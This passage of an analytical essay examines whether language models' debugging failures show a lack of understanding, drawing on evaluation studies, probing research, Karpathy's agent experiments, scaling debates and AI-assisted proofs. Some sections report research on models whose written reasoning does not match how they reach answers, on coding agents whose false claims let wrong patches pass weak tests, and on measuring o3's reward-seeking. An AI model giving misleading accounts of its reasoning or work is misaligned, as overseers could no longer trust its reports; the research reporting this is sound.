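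Firestone recommends making comparisons between people and machines fair by giving machines human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each. One of his examples is image classifiers that confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". The classifiers had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and people who had to choose from such labels agreed with them more often than chance would predict. Prompts in debugging experiments can also force a choice. Daxerer and colleagues told each model that the program contained a bug and asked for the single most likely line, so a model that couldn't find the bug still had to name a line.

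Tools can also make a comparison unfair. A test that gives a model a debugger, which lets a programmer pause a program and inspect its data, partly measures how well the model can operate a tool designed for people. Daxerer and colleagues cite an experiment in which access to Python's debugger lowered the repair rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but raised those of o1-preview, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In another, repair success was 67.9% when an intermediate program managed the debugger for the model and 25.7% when the model operated it directly.

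*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. It uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failing a test of some ability always shows that the ability is missing. A system may have the ability but fail because the test makes an irrelevant demand. For instance, some models assign a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied", but do worse when asked which sentence is better. Asking a model to identify a faulty line by its number makes a similar demand if the model has to count the lines itself.

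A model may also make errors because it can't do enough computation before it answers. That probably explains much of Ministral 3 14B's trouble with unfamiliar symbols, because the trouble mostly disappeared when the model could write out its reasoning.

The third possibility is that two mechanisms interfere with each other. Millière and Rathkopf describe a small network that learned a general method for adding numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. It kept getting new sums wrong until further training removed the answers it had memorized. Something similar may have happened to the models that had to read a plus sign as minus.

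The comparison can also overestimate people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for measuring other minds against an inflated picture of human ability, and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that this is a risk in comparisons between people and neural networks. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that if researchers discount people's slips, they may have to discount some of the models' slips as well. The "competent programmer" in the argument from failure is an idealized figure, because the debugging studies in the table did not give the same tasks to programmers. People also make some of the same errors as models. Song and colleagues list anchoring, in which early information has too much influence on later judgements, and an agent that sticks with its first explanation of a bug makes much the same mistake.

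### Can the distinction excuse any failure?

Someone determined to defend a model can always blame a failure on another obstacle. If no failure could count against competence, the claim that the model is competent would be empty.

Firestone answers with cases in which removing the obstacle did not fix the failure. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that may be only because they lack the right vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar. This made it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language. Similarly, nine image classifiers of the time learned to judge whether two shapes touched, but performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. Firestone found no difference in eyesight or answer options that could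 explain this.

If an obstacle excuses a model's failure, the model should succeed once the obstacle is removed. Debugging studies have supported some excuses but not others. Jiang and colleagues' three models fixed a bug they had always failed on when warned about hidden tests, but seeing a failing test did not help Bansal and colleagues' models repair more programs.

Luu often has models write fuzzers, programs that try to make other software fail by giving it many random inputs. As of June 2026, he found that these fuzzers missed basic cases that a person would cover even in a hurry. When he told the models how the inputs should vary, they still combined the variations badly. More detailed instructions worked, but he had to supply the ideas. The models could evidently carry out a good testing plan but were poor at devising one, which fits their weakness at finding unreported bugs. Yet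 even the poor fuzzers often found serious bugs within minutes.

Two problems remain: the definition refers to ideal conditions, and almost anything can look competent with enough help. If the prompt nearly gives the answer away, as one of Jiang and colleagues' warnings did, success is weak evidence of competence.

It can also be unclear what counts as an obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Models did well on such puzzles until researchers shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without tools.

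The same question arises when DeepSeek-R1 loses track of a confirmed answer. The lapse may be irrelevant to whether the model knows how programs behave. But debugging requires keeping track of the evidence, so no fair test of debugging could remove that requirement.

### How much one failure is worth

If a system without understanding failed on 40% of routine bugs and a system with understanding failed on 2% (both numbers are invented), the first would be 20 times as likely to fail on a routine bug. A failure would therefore favour a lack of understanding by 20 to 1.

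A success favours understanding by only 0.98/0.60, or about 1.63 to 1. But successes add up quickly, and seven of them outweigh one failure, since 1.63⁷ is about 31. If a system fixes 98 bugs out of 100, the evidence in favour of understanding is

(0.98/0.60)⁹⁸ × (0.02/0.40)² ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸ to 1.

The two failures reduce the odds by a factor of 400 and make no practical difference.

One very strange error can be strong evidence that a system lacks understanding, but successes can still outweigh it. Suppose an error occurs in 1% of attempts by a system without understanding and in 0.01% of attempts by a system with it. Observing it once favours a lack of understanding by 100 to 1, and ten successes would outweigh that.

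Memory is a more serious objection. A system without understanding could remember the fix for 95% of bugs and fail on 40% of the rest. It would then fail on 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% of all bugs, the same rate as the system that understands, so a score of 98 out of 100 can't distinguish the two. We can distinguish them with bugs that neither has seen before, because the system that relies on memory will fail on 40% of those and the system that understands on only 2%. Fixing 20 new bugs in a row is about 18,000 times more likely for the system that understands.

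Results on disguised code, such as those of Chen and colleagues, are therefore worth more than a high score on a public benchmark.

The calculation also assumes that the bugs are independent. A hundred similar bugs from one project provide less evidence than a hundred from different projects. Nobody has measured the 2% failure rate, either. If competent programmers failed on 20% of the same tasks under the same conditions, one failure would favour a lack of understanding by only 2 to 1.

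### Why the strangest failures are the ones people hear about

The odds of 20 to 1 apply to a failure in a session chosen at random, but people don't choose anecdotes at random. Suppose a system with understanding produces a bizarre failure once in 10,000 sessions, and a system without it does so 20 times as often. If people run a million sessions a day, the first system produces about 100 bizarre failures a day and the second about 2,000. Either way, there will be bizarre failures to report every day. The existence of such a story is therefore almost no evidence for either view, even if the story is true. The same applies to a success that a company picks for a product launch.

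*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures such failures with new questions modelled on popular social media posts about models failing at elementary tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. A question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and reviewers agreed that a failure would look absurd. The scores therefore don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general, but they are useful because every model answered the same questions repeatedly.

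Google DeepMind's "Humanity's First Exam" has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They scored 100% when one correct answer in several tries was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4% on this stricter measure (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

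Part of the drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time will give four correct answers in a row only 89% of the time, even if nothing about the variants confuses it. The first kind of score measures whether a model can do something at all, although lucky guesses inflate it, while the last kind measures whether it is reliable. A model can have the ability and still be unreliable, and most anecdotes about absurd errors are evidence of unreliability.

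Some kinds of unreliability do count against understanding. A model that always succeeds on one version of a question and always fails on another probably depends on something superficial, whereas noise may explain why a model sometimes miscounts the same mugs. The consistency score combines these two kinds of failure. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the exam provides little evidence about how models handle code.

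For debugging, the distinction matters most in long sessions, where even a reliable agent will make some mistakes and has to notice and correct them.

### Evidence from inside a model

If the behaviour is ambiguous, researchers can check whether a model's internal states contain information about what a program does. Jin and Rinard (2023) did this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* with a small model trained from scratch, so they knew all of its training data.

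The programs control Karel, a simulated robot on an eight-by-eight grid. Karel can move forward, turn left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. Each training example showed five grids before and after a program ran, followed by the program itself, which had 6 to 10 instructions. The model trained on 500,000 such examples only by predicting the next token, and it never saw the grids while a program was running. After training, it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new examples.

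A model could perhaps do this without keeping track of the robot. To find out, Jin and Rinard recorded the model's internal states as it wrote each instruction. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to identify from those states the robot's position relative to its starting point, the direction it was facing, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. Their middle-sized probe scored 79.1% on a combined measure of the three. In the second half of the model's training, this score rose closely in step with the model's ability to write correct programs.

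However, the internal states might contain only a list of the instructions so far, and the probe might have learned to follow them to work out where the robot went. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the instructions meant. In one version, "turn left" meant turn right and vice versa. They worked out where the robot would have gone under the new meanings and trained a new probe to extract this from the original internal states. If the states held only a list of instructions, the new probe should have done as well as the first.

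It scored 76.7%, compared with 66.7% in a second version that scrambled the meanings of all five instructions. The states therefore seem to contain more information about the real meanings than a list of instructions would.

Each control has a weakness. Swapping left and right produces a mirror image of the real path, which a probe can easily compute from the original, so the difference should be small. The scrambled version lowers the score much more, but four of its five instructions turn the robot, compared with two in the original, so the direction may be harder to track. Still, both controls support the same conclusion, and the gap for the mirrored version appeared only as the model learned to write correct programs.

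Jin and Rinard's result refutes the claim that training on next-token prediction can't produce any representation of what a program does. It doesn't show that a commercial model represents a large web framework, because the Karel programs in the study had no loops or conditions and the measure left out most of the grid.

A probe also can't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can sometimes read a feature from a network even though it contributes little to what the network does. Changing the model's internal states is a better test. Jin and Rinard cite an experiment with a model trained on transcripts of Othello games. When researchers edited the model's internal record of the board, its next moves fitted the edited board. In a similar experiment with code in 2026, Wang-Lin and colleagues shifted the internal states of Qwen2.5-7B,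 which made it report more bugs or stop editing.

*Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a model that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained on taxi journeys in New York. It gave usable directions, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from its internal states included nonexistent flyovers and connections. When the prompt included closures and diversions, the model proposed impossible routes. Its success on ordinary journeys had hidden the flaws in its map, though the failures didn't show that it had no map at all. The philosopher Ben Levinstein told the magazine that current research suggests language models combine basic models of parts of the world with shallower rules of thumb. Such a system could fix most bugs in familiar code and still fail in odd ways when something unusual rules out the usual fix.

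### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Successes can also mislead, because a model's written reasoning may have little to do with its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, from July 2026, collects evidence for this. In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall. Another team found that 30% to 60% of the steps in the traces of leading open models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. In a 2024 experiment, rows of dots could replace written reasoning.

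Kambhampati hypothesizes that the models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the reasoning trace works like mumbling to jog one's memory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that a well-known set of negative results from Apple reflected a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Outsiders can't easily check this, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't publish their models' raw traces.

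These experiments are good evidence against treating a trace as an accurate record of how the model found its answer. They are weaker evidence that no reasoning took place, since a model might compute the answer internally while writing something irrelevant. People also give mistaken accounts of how they reached a conclusion.

Coding agents make many false statements while producing correct repairs. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) found at least one faulty claim in 205 of 212 successful runs. The two runs with the most faulty claims, 128 each, both solved their tasks. Often the agent corrected itself later, or the patch didn't depend on the claim. Zeller's first hypothesis was also false, and giving it up was part of good debugging. But some of the agents' false claims led to defects that the tests missed, so wrong patches counted as successes. The worry about wrong reasons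 is justified there, and a better test or a careful reader could have caught the error.

The retrieval hypothesis is hard to test. If it means that models recall text with similar wording, Daxerer and colleagues' finding that new variable names made no measurable difference counts against it. A defender could say that models retrieve more abstract patterns, such as "this loop stops one step early", which survive renaming. But a programmer who recognizes an off-by-one error at a glance is doing something similar. The more abstract the patterns and the more flexibly a model combines them, the less the hypothesis differs from saying that the model understands the code. Millière and Rathkopf would ask whether a model's method works on new cases, not whether it resembles the human one.

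### Naur's theory of the program

Some critics use "understanding" to mean more than tracking what a program does. They often appeal to the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur, who argued in his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building* that a programmer's main product is a theory of the program, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. Naur took this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do certain things intelligently and can also explain, justify and answer questions about them.

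According to Naur, a programmer with a theory of a program can do three things that the documentation alone doesn't make possible: explain how each part of the program relates to the part of the world it deals with, say why each part is the way it is, and respond well to a request for a change, because they see how the new demand resembles what the program already does.

In one of Naur's examples, a second group took over a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, in order to extend it. The group had the code, full documentation and advice from the original developers, but several times it proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's simplicity instead of using facilities the design already offered. The original developers saw the problem at once and found simple solutions within the existing design. In his other example, which is about debugging,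 the programmers who installed and repaired a large industrial monitoring system diagnosed faults almost entirely from what they had learned in years of close work on it. Others with the same documentation regularly ran into difficulties.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, and that nobody can fully revive it from the documents. By the same argument, a language model has only the text. An agent starts each session without having taken part in the program's history, and whatever it works out can disappear when the session ends. If agents also wrote the program, perhaps nobody ever had a theory of it. Critics can point, for example, to Claude Opus 4.8's incomplete use of a new logging function, which resembles the patches to Naur's compiler.

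The argument applies equally to people who inherit old code. Programmers regularly repair programs whose authors have left by reading the code, running it and forming hypotheses. An agent can do these things too. One agent found its bug even in the disguised version of Django. Either it had rebuilt enough of the theory from the code, or the repair didn't require a theory. Either way, a system can debug without the original developers' theory.

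Naur also held that a theory can't be reduced to rules, because it depends on recognizing similarities between situations. This is a strong objection to a program that debugs by following a written list of rules. It applies less clearly to a neural network, which learns similarities from examples without anyone writing them down as rules.

Naur's criteria are useful because researchers can test them without settling what understanding is. They could give an agent and a programmer the same unfamiliar project and the same amount of time, then ask both to explain why certain parts are the way they are and to make a change that is easy for anyone who understands the design. The original developers could judge the answers and patches without knowing who wrote them.

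## What the errors imply for general intelligence and for scaling alone

The last three lines of the argument from failure are about general intelligence, the ability to do almost any intellectual work a person can, and whether scaling alone will produce it. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, made a similar argument in October 2025, starting from his own trouble with coding agents.

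### Code unlike the training data

Karpathy had just published nanochat, a program that trains a small chatbot from scratch for about $100. He wrote nearly all of its roughly 8,000 lines by hand, using autocomplete to finish lines he had begun. He had tried Claude Code and Codex but called them "net unhelpful", as the programmer Simon Willison quotes him in *AGI is still a decade away* (2025).

Karpathy's explanation was that agents do well on code that is common on the internet, and nanochat's wasn't. For example, nanochat uses eight graphics processors at once. Each works out corrections to the model from its share of the data, and the program then combines the eight sets. Most programmers use a ready-made wrapper for this, but Karpathy had written his own routine, and the agents kept trying to use the wrapper instead. The models that read a redefined plus sign as addition made a similar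 mistake.

Karpathy thought general intelligence was about a decade away. In the same interview, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that forecasts of runaway progress usually involve AI automating AI research, the kind of programming the agents had failed at. Karpathy agreed that this was one reason his date was later. But he based much of the estimate on other shortcomings. He wanted an agent he could treat like an employee or an intern, and the models couldn't use a computer well enough for that or remember what someone had taught them.

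Karpathy's account deserves some weight as a report on the models of the time, because he knew the code and had no obvious reason to disparage the agents. But the estimate of a decade assumes that unusual code would remain a problem for years, which a few failed sessions can't show. Autocomplete worked well on the same code when Karpathy chose the place and typed the first few letters. The models could therefore continue code in an unfamiliar style, but they did badly when they had to determine what the program needed without that guidance.

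### The same project in 2026

According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 and left about 80% to agents in December. He still complained that the models made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking.

nanochat resisted for longer. In February 2026, Yuchen Jin of the University of Washington left two agents to speed up its training overnight, and the better one, running Claude Opus 4.6, cut the time from 174.42 to 171.40 minutes, or 1.7%. gu-log's *Karpathy's Honest Take* (2026), a blog post that relays the exchange, has Karpathy replying that he had tried the same thing and "basically failed". Some compiler settings make training 1% faster but can add 30 minutes of compiling beforehand, and he didn't trust a model to notice or mention this. Opus had also named 12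 as the best value for a setting when the table of results clearly showed 20.

Later that month he gave eight agents a processor each and had them try to remove one component of nanochat without making the trained model worse. Rhodes reports in *Karpathy's multi-agent research org experiment* that the agents were good at carrying out a well-described idea but poor at designing experiments. One agent found that a larger network made better predictions, which is true but uninteresting because the agent hadn't accounted for the extra computation a larger network uses.

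In March, Karpathy tried a stricter arrangement called autoresearch. An agent repeatedly changes the training code, trains a small model for a fixed time, typically five minutes, and measures how well the model predicts unseen text. It keeps changes that improve the result and undoes the others. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together they cut the time to train a larger model from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to VentureBeat's *Andrej Karpathy's new open source autoresearch lets you run hundreds of AI*.

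Out of 700 changes, some will look better by luck, but these 20 also helped a larger model that the agent hadn't been tuning, so luck can't explain most of the gain. It is less clear how much the agent's ideas contributed. Critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that try variations automatically. He replied that a language model is far more powerful because it can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. Running 700 random changes to the same settings would have shown how much more powerful it was.

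The fixed time limit also prevents the February mistake. A larger network trains more slowly, so it gets through less text in five minutes and does better only if its extra size makes up for that. Karpathy had built into the procedure judgement that the agents lacked. The failure and the success were only weeks apart, so the procedure may have mattered more than any change in the models. He seems to have drawn a similar lesson, saying in a March interview transcribed in Versolexis' *Andrej Karpathy on code agents, autoresearch and the loopy era of AI* that when agents fail, it largely feels like a lack of skill in the person using them.

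The agent's 11% gain was useful but modest. Earlier in March, switching to a different set of training texts had cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, or 27%, according to the leaderboard in *nanochat*'s documentation, which lists Karpathy and another contributor for that change.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a similar project with a longer history, in which people compete to train a small model to a set standard as fast as possible on the same eight processors. METR (2026) classified all 77 records up to March 2026, with help from Claude Code. An AI agent shares credit with a person for four of them. None of the four involved a deep new idea, but most recent human records didn't either, so METR doesn't conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people.

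One of those four records is about debugging. An agent called Station found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings. Nothing had crashed, and the people working on the code had missed the bug for months. This is one success from an unknown number of attempts, and METR couldn't tell how much a person had directed the agent. Still, agents usually miss unreported bugs of this kind.

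*NanoGPT-Bench*, an evaluation by the company Intology, is less favourable to AI agents. Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch recovered only 9.3% of the progress people had made on the same problems. They used most of their computation to adjust numerical settings and rarely tried a new algorithm. Intology also builds a research agent, which holds one of the four records, so it has some incentive to show that general-purpose agents fall short.

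Karpathy's observation therefore held up better than the forecast he drew from it. Within five months, agents went from unhelpful to somewhat useful on the same project, though they were now improving finished code against a measurement instead of helping to design it. His doubts about their ideas lasted longer. The experiments also don't test whether an agent can learn on the job like an employee, which was a large part of his argument that it would take a decade. He later chose to work on the kind of automation he had doubted. In May 2026, Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported that he was joining Anthropic to help start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to continue text.

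### Why more of the same might not be enough

Sutskever argues that models generalize far worse than people do, and his argument doesn't depend on any one bug. He compares a model to a student who has practiced competitive programming for 10,000 hours, because companies collect every competition problem they can find, generate variations and train models on those too. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the text a model has and knows much less, but wouldn't make some of the mistakes that models make.

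In his interview with Patel, Sutskever divides recent AI history into a period of research from 2012 to 2020 and a period of scaling from 2020 to 2025. Scaling suited companies as a low-risk investment because more data and computation reliably gave a better model. But the supply of text is finite, and he thinks 100 times the present scale would make a difference but doubts it would transform everything.

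A simplified version of the mathematics shows why someone might think so. In pre-training, a model's prediction error L falls with the computation C roughly as

L = L₀ + aC^(−b)

where L₀ is the error that no amount of computation removes, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If b is 0.05, a figure chosen for illustration, 100 times the computation shrinks the removable part of the error by only about 21%, since 100^(−0.05) is 0.79. The formula can't settle the dispute, however, because it predicts average error on text. A small improvement in that average could still include whatever a model needs to find a bug it used to miss.

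Sutskever defends deep learning. When Patel mentioned a difficulty with value functions, which estimate partway through a task whether things are going well, Sutskever answered that Patel's comment showed a lack of faith in deep learning. Without a value function, a model that spends a thousand steps on a hopeless repair learns nothing until it has submitted the result and received a score. With one, it could learn much earlier that the approach was bad. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but not to fix poor generalization by themselves.

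The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus draws a stronger conclusion in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (June 2025), which relies on an Apple study of models that write out their reasoning. One of the study's puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Claude solved it less than 80% of the time with seven discs and almost never with eight. Marcus considers this disqualifying, since first-year students write programs that solve the puzzle for any number of discs.

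Extra chances to slip can't explain Claude's drop to almost nothing between seven discs and eight, unless it was already doing very badly at seven. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven discs and 255 for eight. If each move independently has the same chance p of being right, the success rates are p¹²⁷ and p²⁵⁵, so the second is almost exactly the square of the first. A model that succeeds 80% of the time with seven discs should then succeed about 64% of the time with eight. Claude may have lost track of its position in the sequence, abandoned the task, or reached its output limit.

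Marcus concedes that many people also fail with eight discs. Iman Mirzadeh, who co-led the Apple study, told him that the researchers' argument didn't rest on the models merely having limits. Judging from the models' written thoughts, Mirzadeh claimed, "their process is not logical and intelligent". The researchers had also given the models the solution method, and performance didn't improve even though the models only had to follow it.

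Failing even when following a known method is a real weakness, and it resembles the models' trouble with writing out every step of a program's execution. But the claim about process depends on the written thoughts recording that process accurately, and Kambhampati, whom Marcus cites as an ally, gives reason to doubt that they do. Bubeck's remark about a training quirk also appears to concern this study.

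On human limits, Marcus replies that general intelligence should combine human adaptiveness with a computer's reliability. That is a sensible engineering goal, but most people would fail to meet it, so a model's failure to meet it can't show that the model lacks human-like understanding. A model could also solve the puzzle by writing the standard program and running it. Marcus accepts that models sometimes do this, though not reliably, and sees their doing so as support for hybrid systems. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, by Belle and Marcus, argues for combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, in which a program follows explicit rules, and against the idea that scaling alone is enough.

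Marcus hasn't changed his mind. In April 2026, he wrote in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that the Apple study had been vindicated.

### Why present methods might be enough

Karpathy made one of the clearest arguments for the other side when he announced the results of autoresearch. He wrote that an agent can improve any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. AI training has many such metrics, so agents can test ideas on small models, and a company can then try the best ones at larger and larger scales. He expected every leading company to do this and called it "just engineering". He admitted that nanochat's training code was only 630 lines and that a company's is vastly larger.

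If this works, present models can lack some of what general intelligence requires, as long as they are good enough to help find it. This is a serious problem for the sixth line of the argument from failure, which assumes that scaling and new ideas are separate, because scaled-up models might supply the ideas.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks something like this has begun. In October, Clark told economists and bankers to expect rapid change, citing AI systems that now work at the frontier of science, sometimes on their own (Clark 2026, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*). Clark acknowledges both describing these events and taking part in them.

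Forecasters who take the possibility seriously still differ widely. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil in November. Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50% chance that before 2029 AI research will accelerate itself and produce systems more competent than any human expert. Erdil puts the chance at around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Patel chose these two for a debate, so their opinions don't indicate what researchers in general believe.

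The difficulty for Karpathy's argument is that there may be no quick way to measure the missing ability. Autoresearch measured prediction error, which takes five minutes. Sutskever complains that models generalize badly to work they haven't practised, and a company can't check that in five minutes on a small model. If researchers found a good, quick test for this, Karpathy's argument would be much stronger. Improvements found on small models may also fail on large ones.

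### What people mean by scaling

People on both sides use "scaling" to mean several different things. The table lists four of them, along with how each might improve debugging and a comparison that would isolate its effect.

| What grows | How it might help with debugging | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | More programs and repairs to learn from | Smaller and larger models with the same later training |
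| Reinforcement learning | More practice on repairs that tests can score | Versions saved at different points of one training run |
| Thinking time | More steps before the model answers | One model with different limits on its reasoning |
| Tools | Results of real runs in place of predictions | One model with and without them |

Sutskever's doubts about scaling up 100-fold apply most clearly to pre-training. He describes reinforcement learning as a second kind of scaling, then says he wouldn't call it that, since the important question is whether a company is using its computation productively. Karpathy, in a post quoted by Willison, called reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers the major new stage of training in 2025. People can say that the progress since then supports Sutskever or refutes him, depending on whether they count this training as a new idea or as more computation.

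The improvement in debugging doesn't settle this, because the models that lost track of planted bugs in 2025 and those that found nearly all of them in October 2026 took different tests and differ in every row of the table except tools. Suppose an old model that answers at once finds 60% of a set of bugs, and a new model that reasons at length finds 95%. Separating the effects of training and thinking time requires testing the old model with the same time to think. If it then found 90%, thinking time would explain most of the gain, and if it found 62%, training would explain almost all of it.

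Some of the earlier experiments vary one thing at a time. Written reasoning helped Ministral 3 14B with unfamiliar symbols, and tools helped Luna 6 with rewritten programs. Size made little difference among the Mistral models, although they may also differ in other ways. These results suggest that written reasoning and tools can matter a great deal, but they don't show what made the newest models so much better than those of 2025.

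Researchers would need several versions of the same model to separate the effects of training. Højmark and colleagues had saved versions of o3 from a single run, but they measured how much it sought reward, not how well it debugged. Outsiders also don't know how companies divide computation between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Sutskever said that companies now use more for reinforcement learning, but he was relying on posts he had seen on Twitter.

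In the NanoGPT speedrun, the processors and the target stay the same, so any gain has to come from better methods. Between May 2024 and March 2026, the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques taken directly from elsewhere, 3.0 to adaptations of existing work and 1.6 to ideas invented for the competition, which multiply to roughly the total.

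Large companies use such ideas too. The speedrun's best-known invention, a training method called Muon, was used to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. No leading company, then, relies on scaling in the argument's strict sense of adding computation without new ideas. Even if the seventh line is true, we can infer little from it about what these companies will eventually achieve. Ideas and scale are also hard to separate in practice because, as METR notes, the most valuable innovations have been those that help more as models grow.

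### New theorems as evidence of reasoning

In August 2026, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* described AI models as nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. The same month, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that there was no progress toward solving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how far the number of primes can differ from a simple estimate. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

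The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

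There were other such results that autumn. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, no practical algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximation. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a linear-time method for the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to connect a network using links with the smallest total weight. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

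These results are hard to explain as text that only resembles correct work, because a Lean proof with a gap fails, whereas a wrong patch can pass weak tests. Memory can't explain them either, since nobody had written the proofs before. Even if the models recombined known pieces, as a defender of the retrieval hypothesis could argue, finding a combination that proves an open conjecture is a search by any ordinary standard. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a remark in Quanta Magazine by the mathematician Filippo Nuccio that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, but human mathematicians also build on existing work.

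The critic's better reply is that much of the success came from the checker, which can make a reliable system out of an unreliable model. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, and a model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of writing the whole proof without an error is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. If a checker accepts or rejects each step as it comes, the model can retry only the rejected steps and needs about 2,000 attempts in total.

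Lean can confirm that a statement follows from earlier ones, but it can't determine whether the statement brings the proof any closer, and most true statements don't. Someone still has to choose which steps to attempt, and that is the hard part of the search. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Claude shared this work. Alpöge led the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to the article.

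That makes the most famous result weaker evidence of what a model can do by itself than some lesser results. Torres cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. Nobody knows how many prompts failed. The number hardly matters for the claim that models can't reason at all, because failures elsewhere wouldn't invalidate a successful proof, but it would matter for a claim about reliability.

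The fourth line of the argument from failure therefore no longer holds as a general claim about language models. At least some of their successes require more than producing text that resembles correct solutions. Højer could still deny that this is reasoning, since on that account no output could show reasoning, but then the debugging errors can't show its absence either. Marcus can fairly point out that a model working with Lean is a hybrid, so its success doesn't show that scaling alone is enough. However, Lean only checked the proofs and didn't contribute any of the ideas.

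Sutskever's position is harder to assess. He compares the models to a heavily drilled student, and mathematics with automatic checking is exactly where such a student should excel. But he doesn't expect the student, who learns to solve competition problems, to become a great researcher. The models went from problems with known answers to problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. Within mathematics, at least, their training seems to have generalized much better than his comparison suggests.

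### From checked answers to ordinary engineering

Karpathy argues that models become strong at tasks they can practise. In a November 2025 post quoted by Willison, he wrote that a model can practise a task if it can start again as often as necessary, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic score. Repairing a program with a failing test meets all three conditions. Deciding whether an odd behaviour is a bug meets the first two, but usually can't be scored automatically.

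Aktagon's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (2026) summarizes a later talk in which he gave an example of the resulting unevenness. A model that can restructure a 100,000-line program may also advise someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, even though they need to bring the car.

Success carries over to ordinary software that has good checks. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, used a version of autoresearch on Liquid, a program his company has maintained for 20 years. After about 120 experiments, Liquid ran 53% faster on its benchmarks. Willison considers Liquid's 974 tests essential to this result because they let the agent find out at once whether a change had broken anything.

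The trouble with nanochat in February shows what happens when checks are incomplete. Training speed was easy to measure, but the agent also had to weigh compile time and work out why Karpathy had written certain lines the way he did. Lean avoids this problem because the statement of a theorem contains everything the proof has to establish, though people still had to make sure the statement was the right one. Most programs have no such statement of everything they have to do. Users' expectations, the maintainers' habits and future changes all matter, and much of this isn't written down.

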